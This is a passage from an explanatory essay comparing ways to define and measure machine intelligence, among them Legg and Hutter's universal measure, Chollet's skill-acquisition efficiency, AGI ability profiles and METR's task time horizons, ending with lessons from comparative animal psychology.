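Legg and Hutter knew this could happen. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple, and they found that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. The translator argument also limits how much any weight can change, but the limit is loose, since a ten-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of 1,024.

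Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much damage this can do in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe a trap environment in which an agent that starts with the action AIXI would take never gets any reward again, while any other first action earns the maximum reward forever. A reference machine can give this trap 99.9% of the weight by assigning it a very short program and making every other program only about ten bits longer. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that happens to start with a different action scores at least 0.999, however stupidly it behaves afterwards.

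A more elaborate trap imitates ordinary environments until the agent departs from a chosen behaviour, then cuts off all reward. With this trap, Leike and Hutter can give any behaviour that a program could produce, even doing nothing, a score as close to the top as they like. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective without a natural reference machine.

These machines are plainly contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but defining a natural machine is difficult. They cite Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, which failed because no stable ranking exists. Requiring the reference machine to have a short translator to and from some ordinary machine does not help much either, because someone then has to choose the ordinary machine.

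The preference for simplicity is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. The razor is a sensible guide for choosing between explanations of the same observations. It is less obvious that success in simple environments should count for more, because the places where people want to use AI, such as hospitals, are not simple.

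### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's definition separates a learner from what it produces. The learner, which he calls the intelligent system, goes through a series of training situations and receives feedback. It then produces a skill program, which faces new situations without further help. For a neural network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. Chollet attributes intelligence only to the learner, because he regards skill as its output.

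For each task, the measure takes this form:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The score is the average of this quantity over the scope, which is the set of tasks that the system can learn to do well enough and that the evaluator cares about. The parts have exact definitions:

- Skill (θ) is the average score that the skill program would get over many evaluations. In the version of the formula that Chollet finds more useful in practice, it is a fixed level that counts as solving the task.
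- Value (ω) is the importance that the evaluator attaches to reaching that level of skill at that task.
- Generalisation difficulty (GD) measures how much of the solution the training leaves out. Take the shortest program that solves the task, and suppose you already have the original system and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training. GD is the fraction of the solution that you would still have to supply.
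- Priors (P) are the fraction of that shortest solution which the system contains before training begins.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training, added up and divided by the length of the solution.

Chollet also averages over the system's possible courses of training, weighting each by its probability, so a system that learns the task only when its training happens to go well gets a lower score.

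Generalisation difficulty, the least familiar of these quantities, measures how much the shortest rule that fits the training data is missing when it is applied to the test data. Chollet illustrates it with labelled points on a line. In training, the system learns that the point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the test point, which is at −0.1 and is labelled true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one classifies the test point correctly.

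Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that was useless in the past. For example, a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get as many sweets as possible would have done well so far, but would not be well educated. This argument goes against the spirit of Legg and Hutter's weights, which reward agents for assuming that the simplest explanation will hold.

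The definition of experience penalises learners for being slow but not for receiving repetitive lessons. If one learner picks up everything relevant in the first ten steps and another needs all 100, the last 90 steps add only to the slow learner's experience.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at tasks of equal value. For system A, the difficulty is 0.6, with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, which gives 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2.0. For system B, the difficulty is 0.3, with priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.4, which gives 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 0.33. A is therefore six times as intelligent as B on Chollet's measure, although a test that recorded only skill would score them equally.

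Priors count against B twice. They make the denominator larger, and they limit the difficulty, because a system that starts with half of the solution has at most half of it left to find.

### How skill can be bought

Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers can raise a system's skill by adding more of either. His lookup table gets its skill from data. If the player and one opponent in a video game can each stand on any of 100 squares, a complete table needs 10,000 entries. With a second opponent it needs a million, so the developer must collect a hundred times as much data or rely more on near matches.

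The table's performance in a situation unlike any it has stored depends entirely on its rule for deciding which situations are similar. Adding more data does not change that rule.

If a developer instead supplies skill through priors, by writing the whole solution into a system, the system scores zero in Chollet's formula. The priors term rises to 1, and the difficulty term falls to zero because the system has nothing left to find.

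Legg and Hutter had considered a similar table and reached the opposite conclusion. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every answer in a gigantic list, to argue that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter replied that if a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, "we simply do not care" whether it is clever or absurdly inefficient. They pointed out that we would not consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Their measure rewards fast learning within an environment, since an agent that takes a long time to find out what to do misses rewards, but it doesn't account for what the agent knew beforehand.

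Part of this disagreement is about purpose. An airline that wants a reliable autopilot has no reason to mind if its skill comes from built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. A research director deciding which project to continue should mind, because skill gained that way is poor evidence of how a system will do on the next task. The number of tasks also matters. Legg and Hutter were thinking of infinitely many environments, and no developer could build a lookup table covering them all. Gaining skill without intelligence is much easier on a benchmark with a few hundred tasks.

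### Turning the formulas into tests

Both formulas contain algorithmic complexities, so nobody can calculate either score exactly. Legg and Hutter respond by distinguishing a definition from a test, using randomness as an example. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed set of statistical tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter would rather define the ideal exactly and accept that every practical test falls short of it.

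They suggested approximating the sum by generating programs at random, running the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weighting the results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) developed a practical version. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks and multiplies performance on each by a weight. This version can be computed, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, and the formula no longer offers any guidance on how to choose them.

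*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) makes a related complaint, that the universal definitions lack a concrete family of tasks whose difficulty can be stated. It offers one built from combinations of rules, where the difficulty depends on which rules, and how many, the system does not meet in training. Three of the family's four levels test only local generalisation, and the fourth goes slightly further.

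Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, addresses incomputability and the reference machine together. He measures difficulty by Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps scores 20 + 10 = 30. A short program that runs for a very long time therefore counts as complex, and a search for the least complex program does not have to wait for programs that never stop.

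His reference machine is a language model, and his programs are prompts. A prompt takes few bits if the model assigns its words high probability. In the test, an AI system has to continue a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", which the reference model can do from the prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". That prompt is a short program for a machine trained on human writing, but a program for a bare computer would have to include the whole map. Twelve models that took the test did worse on items with higher calculated difficulty, with a rank correlation of −0.79. A different reference model would give somewhat different difficulties. Still, an evaluator can defend using human culture as the reference, and doing so makes it much harder to pass off a rigged machine as neutral.

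Hernández-Orallo also points out that the ARC puzzles do not use Chollet's formula. Chollet acknowledged this in 2019, when he listed the lack of a measure of generalisation difficulty among his benchmark's weaknesses. He hoped to estimate that difficulty from how well people did on each puzzle. An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, and it reflects skill-acquisition efficiency only to the extent that the puzzles' design keeps priors and experience low.

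### Whose tasks count

The choice of tasks and values can reverse a ranking on Chollet's measure, just as the choice of reference machine can on Legg and Hutter's. Suppose system A has an efficiency of 2.0 at grid puzzles and 0.33 at card games, and system B has the reverse. They tie if the evaluator values both tasks equally. An evaluator who values grid puzzles three times as much as card games scores A at 3.17 and B at 1.50, and one with the opposite preference swaps those scores.

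*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) calls both measures highly subjective because they treat intelligence as a property of software, when what software does depends on the machine that interprets it. It prefers to define intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, which accounts for energy as well as data.

Chollet accepts that his values are subjective and argues that they must be. According to the no free lunch theorem, all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a system can be general only over some chosen range. The human range has odd gaps. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of towns on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining town. Chollet would give tasks irrelevant to people a value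 of zero, and he rejects an absolute scale for all intelligence.

For someone who wants human-like AI, this is an advantage over a universal measure, on which people might not do well. Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning algorithms might outscore a person, since so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Chollet's definition, however, could cover too small a range. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied tightly to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

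It may help to ask how satisfactory each definition is, rather than which one is correct. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that a definition of this kind could only be more or less satisfactory, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) borrows his four standards for judging one. It should stay close to ordinary usage, be exact, be simple, and lead to further discoveries. In Carnap's example, zoologists stopped classing whales as fish because the narrower concept of fish was more useful to them.

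Both formulas are exact. Researchers have used Legg and Hutter's to prove theorems, including the ones that count against it. Chollet's led to a benchmark that thousands of people have worked on, although the benchmark is based more on his argument than on his formula. Chen prefers a third definition, which combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions.

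### Counting what a pretrained model knows

Chollet's formula assumes that a system begins each task with only its built-in priors, but a language model begins already pretrained on much of the internet. That text counts as priors if the intelligent system is the finished model, and as experience if the system is the laboratory's training procedure applied to a blank network. This choice may have little effect on the denominator, which adds priors and experience together, but it may change the numerator more, because Chollet judges difficulty relative to what the system contained at the start.

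Only information relevant to the task counts toward a model's priors, so knowledge of tax law adds almost nothing to its priors for a grid puzzle. But the model's training text may include discussions of such puzzles and programs that solve them. Measuring how much of a solution this text supplies would still require finding the shortest program that extracts the solution from a network with billions of adjustable numbers.

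General training also reduces the amount of specific training a model needs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models on chess, withheld the training signal for one skill, keeping the king safe, and later restored it. Models that got the signal back early acquired the skill only when their general training had reached a certain level. In Othello, a player with no legal move must pass, and models with no previous training on this rule learned it within about eight updates. An evaluator would call this remarkably efficient if they counted only those eight updates as experience, but not if they included the general training.

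One reply is that pretraining is a model's equivalent of evolution. People also start with brains shaped by natural selection, and nobody lowers their test scores for it. Chollet's description of evolution suggests why the comparison is strained. He calls evolution a very narrow channel, which can pass on only what affects survival and stays the same for many generations. People therefore inherit only basic knowledge, most of which they share with other primates: objects persist, agents have goals, small quantities add up, and space has a certain layout.

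Pretraining passes on what people learned after birth and wrote down, so it is more like schooling, though no pupil could read a thousandth of the text in a lifetime.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question by starting the count when the test begins. Models played chess, Go and Hex over 20 rounds of learning. After each round, a model reviewed its training games and revised a store of notes, strategies and small programs, while its network stayed fixed. The researchers measured the gain in score on games outside the training set, up to the point where improvement levelled off, and divided it by the cost of learning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only 57, but Claude Fable 5 reached the highest final level. A laboratory's choice between them would therefore depend on whether it valued skill or efficiency.

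This is the closest anyone has come to applying Chollet's idea as a working measure on leading models, but it does not account for most of the priors. Subtracting the initial score adjusts for how well a model played at the start, but not for everything it had read about chess strategy, which could help it write better notes. The ranking also depends on the task and on the prices companies charge. In NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 with practice.

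Two learning methods applied to the same pretrained model start with the same knowledge, so a laboratory comparing them can mostly ignore this issue. It matters a great deal in comparisons with people, because Chollet recommends that the systems compared have similar priors. The evaluator therefore has to say whether pretraining counts as part of a model's priors.

### What a laboratory would build

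A laboratory aiming to score well on Legg and Hutter's measure would build an agent that maximises reward and try it in as many simulated worlds as it could generate. It would start with simple worlds, because the measure gives them most of the weight. It would have no reason to limit data or computing power before the test, so making the agent larger and training it for longer would be a good strategy. The resulting agent might be very capable without resembling a person in how it learns or what it does well.

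Chollet's definition would direct more of the effort towards learning. He expected it to encourage program synthesis, in which a system writes a new program for each task, and research into the best order for presenting lessons. *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)*, a machine-learning researcher's commentary on the paper, also suggests meta-learning, which trains a system to adapt to a new task after a few updates, and contrasts this with training an agent on 200 million frames of Atari games.

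Chollet also advises developers to build in the basic knowledge that people are born with. He argues that nothing can learn from data without making some assumptions about it, and that shared assumptions make comparisons with people fairer. But a laboratory that maximised his formula literally might remove some of that knowledge and have the system learn it instead. The information would then count as experience, which adds no more to the denominator than priors do and may leave the difficulty higher.

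Chollet's formula counts only information, so it also doesn't penalize a laboratory that spends a fortune on each puzzle. He mentions computing, time, energy and risk as things that others might want to include, but they would have to add those terms themselves. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and takes this as support for Chollet's definition, but it is comparing their cost, which his formula leaves out.

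## Measures defined by human abilities and human working time

Legg and Hutter's formula needs quantities that nobody can calculate, and Chollet's leaves the evaluator to decide which tasks count. Some researchers have taken the more practical approach of measuring machines by human abilities or human working time. Psychologists already have tests for most human mental abilities, and people can estimate how long a piece of work takes. An ability profile compares a machine with people one ability at a time, while a time horizon measures how long the tasks a machine can do would take a person.

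### An AGI score in ten parts

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which almost all major intelligence tests for people now draw on. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. It has the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One well-known version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and formed their ten domains from the rest.

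Each domain is worth 10% of the total, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI. The published scores are for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Much newer models have replaced both.

| Domain | A typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a long document | 6% | 10% |
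| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Update a short list of numbers, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film seen last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
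| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Ten of the 30 points gained between the two models came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing new memories.

The definition specifies tasks but not the exact questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time, and a company cannot raise its score simply by training on published answers. Two careful graders may therefore reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits them with taking their list of abilities from a theory that AI researchers cannot revise to suit their models. But it points out that graders still have to decide how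 to adapt human tests to machines, how to treat memory and how to combine the results.

### What the average hides

A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage scores 90%, the same as a system that gets 90% of the marks in every domain. The second might make a good colleague, but the first would need to be told every morning who it works with and what the project is. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case themselves and compare it to amnesia. They liken a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

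The total also depends on how the domains are divided. The list of 16 abilities combines long-term storage and retrieval into one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Combining them and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61% and that of the system with amnesia from 90% to 94%, even though neither system's memory would have improved.

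*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the scores, so that strong domains make up less for weak ones. The measure raises each domain score, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this gives the ordinary average, and low scores count for more as *p* falls. With *p* at ½, the system with amnesia drops to 81%, while the even one stays at 90%. GPT-5 drops to 49% and GPT-4 to 15%.

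Lowering *p* further toward zero brings the result closer to the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any domain is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, and a developer would not see the progress between them. The proposal addresses this by calculating the score for a range of powers and using the area under the resulting curve. That is a sensible compromise for ranking models, but a developer deciding what to fix would still do better with the ten separate scores.

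Graders also have to decide whether a workaround counts as an ability. Many AI systems compensate for poor long-term memory by processing a whole project at once or searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they give a false impression of generality. They suggest that a real memory might continually adjust the model's own settings. By that standard, the notes that helped models improve at chess in the *Agent Plasticity* experiments are not quite memory. But many forgetful people rely on notes to do their jobs, so a workaround may still deserve credit as part of an ability.

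### Google DeepMind's profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets out a framework that considers what a system can accomplish and ignores how it does so. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts work and customers use them together anyway. They would therefore count the notebook, at least if it came with the system. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a person would seem to become more intelligent when given a calculator.

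Their list also has ten entries, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties.

Evaluators would first give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults who had completed secondary school. Finally, they would report the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty. A system might beat 99% of people at reasoning and 30% at social cognition. The framework does not combine these percentages into one score, so nobody has to decide how much strong reasoning makes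 up for weak social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to perform well in many real situations. Most people would not meet this standard, because they are below the median on at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten, though the true share is larger because human abilities correlate. A machine could therefore miss this standard and still be more capable overall than most people in the sample.

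For now the framework lacks many of the tests it needs. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they consider existing tests insufficient, partly because so many are public. The gap for learning is serious because learning is the most important ability in Chollet's account of intelligence. The company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), invited the public to help build the missing tests in a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

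### Human working time as the unit

Fletcher and Khan describe another human-based measure, the "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. A machine passes the test for a particular job if an employer hires it without knowing it is a machine. In Mann's view, AI becomes transformative once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The test would give developers very little guidance, because a machine may improve for years before anyone hires it.

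METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a finer unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Such a person needs three seconds to pick out the one shell script in a list of files, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input to a physics simulation, and eight hours to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster.

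METR gives each task to a model several times and records how often it succeeds. It then fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

- t is the time that people take to do the task.
- h is the model's time horizon.
- β (beta) is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's own version uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of β but not the curve.

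Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance falls to about 23%.

The curve also gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 is 1.386, and dividing this by the slope gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% length is four hours halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes. In METR's original data, 80% horizons were also four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

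METR (2026) advises against extending the same curve to estimate the task length at which a machine succeeds 99% of the time. The extension gives about 70 seconds, but measuring this horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third. A long task must also be a connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics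 problems still count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

### Whose hours?

The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR timed professionals in these fields as they worked on the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models and tried to finish quickly. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these timed attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours.

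METR estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the estimate is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR excluded the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But a professional giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Counting such attempts would have increased the estimated task lengths and therefore the models' time horizons.

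When nobody finishes a task, someone has to guess how long it would take a person. *Think Fast* (2026) describes how METR handled this for HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks. In all, 140 people made 563 attempts, and for tasks that none of them completed, METR used a forecast from the task's creator. These guesses matter most for the longest tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that should take a person at least eight hours, but it had timed people successfully on only five of those 31.

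METR (2026) later estimated that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four. Errors of this size tend to inflate the horizons of the best models, because METR has overestimated a disproportionate share of the tasks it lists as longest.

Familiarity with the work matters even more. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A four-hour horizon measured against outsiders could therefore shrink to between 13 and 48 minutes when measured against people who know the software. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

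### The horizons of 2026

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The horizons of the leading models in between doubled roughly every seven months. On the larger set of tasks, METR found faster growth among recent models, with a doubling time of 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on METR's measure, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range of uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. To estimate this length, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude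 Mythos Preview, but METR considers any reading above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

A model's headline horizon can fall when the model improves. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very short tasks also change the curve for long ones. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's headline horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The headline horizon fell because occasional mistakes on easy tasks had made the curve flatter, and a flatter curve stays higher for longer tasks. A developer who eliminated the model's careless mistakes would therefore lower its headline score, so anyone using the horizon as a feedback signal should watch both figures.

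The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. When METR counted only its private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public ones. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those public tasks.

Human working time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Some of the apparent speed of progress may come from models crossing the range where longer tasks are hardly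 more difficult.

In November 2026 METR published results on a new set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgment. For example, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they continued to improve quickly at work that a computer can check.

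A single number of hours cannot describe this unevenness. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do only about two minutes' worth of making coffee in a real kitchen. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon for everyday research at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

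METR has also tried using human cost as the unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. The trial task was to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made it more than 20 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human work. The six models it tested had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. This measure gives credit for partial success and includes the cost of computing, but the estimate of human cost is based largely on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

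### People as the reference

All these measures use people as the standard, but they differ in which people they use. Fletcher and Khan point out that "human-level" could refer to the best person at each task, a person chosen at random or an average. The wording of the goal also affects forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Both dates now look outdated, but the 69-year gap is still instructive because the two goals sound much alike.

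Chollet argues for the human standard on the grounds that a system can be general only over some chosen range of tasks. People are very adaptable within the range of problems of human life, which is also where they want help from machines and can judge the results.

This is a good argument for testing machines on problems that matter to people, but it does not show that a machine should have the same strengths and weaknesses as a person. The Hendrycks score depends on that further claim, because a system that designed superb medicines but had no sense of rhythm would lose a point for lacking it.

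In a 2022 essay, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects to human-likeness as a goal because it could harm workers, a danger he calls the Turing Trap. A machine that does what a worker already does can replace that worker, who then loses wages and bargaining power, whereas a machine that does something no person can do is more likely to make the worker's time more valuable. He asks readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. The Greeks would have had plenty of free pottery and woven tunics, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. He also thinks tax systems already push companies too far towards replacing workers, because they tax wages more heavily than capital.

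The time horizon fits his description closely. METR explains it as the amount of human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A laboratory that used only this figure to choose between models could not identify one that was mediocre alone but doubled its users' productivity.

The best reply to Brynjolfsson's warning is that people can measure replacement without wanting it. Workers, governments and safety researchers need to know when machines can take over a job. Brynjolfsson himself seems to see some value in human-level measures, since he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. Machines can also replace people without being human-like, as power looms did with weavers. His warning has more force when a laboratory uses the measure to decide what to build. The laboratory could then add a second measure, such as how much faster people work with the system's help. METR notes that this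 requires much richer data, such as recordings of people's screens.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors argued instead in 2026 that human ability is a poor definition of generality, because people are specialists shaped by evolution for a limited set of problems. They would prefer systems that specialise, learn new skills, surpass people at anything important that people do, and do useful things that people cannot. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, does not need to be good at conversation.

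Human standards are harder to avoid than this suggests. Someone has to decide which tasks are important, and nobody can tell whether a system surpasses people without measuring people. Specialized systems may also do worse than general ones in their own field. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, general-purpose commercial models scored higher than the winning contest entry, though they could use far more computing power. LeCun and his co-authors have a stronger argument about gaps in a system's skills. If the goal is to learn skills quickly when someone needs them, a low score for a skill that nobody has asked the system to learn is only a minor fault. In this respect their goal is close to Chollet's, although they object to the word "general".

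Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues went further in 2025 and urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They argued that the term creates an illusion of agreement, encourages poor science and hides choices about values behind what looks like a technical target. They also described a "goal lottery", by analogy with Hooker's hardware lottery, in which a goal wins because it attracts money and attention, not because it is good. They prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

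The two lists of ten abilities give them some support, because the lists differ even though both teams included leading researchers and started from psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of general intelligence, while Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware, and measure it separately. Burnell and colleagues also treat social cognition as its own faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several domains.

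Still, a published list lets readers see where two definitions of AGI differ, which is hard to do with a company's one-sentence definition. The weakness of specific goals, as chess showed long ago, is that researchers can reach one after another without producing a machine that learns anything new by itself. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays should measure how well the software reads them and need not care about AGI. A laboratory trying to build a machine that can take up unfamiliar work as readily as a person does needs a broader measure, and must say which people and what work it has in mind.

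## Why comparing people and machines needs a shared signal

A person and a machine can get different scores on the same test for reasons that have little to do with the ability it is meant to measure. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared results on simple grid puzzles shown as pictures. People solved 73% of them, while OpenAI's o3 model, which could write small programs to help, solved 29%. The model may have reasoned badly, but it may also have misread the pictures, misunderstood the instructions, or found the answer but written it down incorrectly. A developer who uses the gap as a feedback signal needs to know which of these happened, because each needs a different fix.

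### Horses, fish and pigeons

Psychologists first met this problem when studying animals. In 1904 crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans answer sums by tapping a hoof, and a committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap out a number written on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time if not. Questioners who knew the answer moved their heads very slightly when Hans reached it. He couldn't do arithmetic, but he had learned to notice that movement and stop tapping.

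A low score can mislead as well. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman studied reversal learning, in which an animal learns to choose, say, the left of two doors to get food. Once it does so reliably, the food moves to the right door, and later back again. Rats learn each new reversal faster than the last, but the fish in his experiments did not improve. Macphail (1987) recalls that Bitterman classed the performance of every species he tested on such problems as either "ratlike" or "fishlike".

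Bitterman saw that the fish might have done badly for some other reason. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, quote his 1965 list of possible causes, which includes the task's demands on the senses and muscles, how hungry the animal is, and how much it likes the reward. He called these contextual variables. Experimenters can't make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, because there is no common unit of hunger. Bitterman's solution was to test fish over a wide range of hunger. If they don't improve at any level, hunger does not explain the failure, and the experimenter can test the next possible cause. This method is called systematic variation, and Abramson (2023), in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology*, still teaches it as a way to choose between rival explanations.

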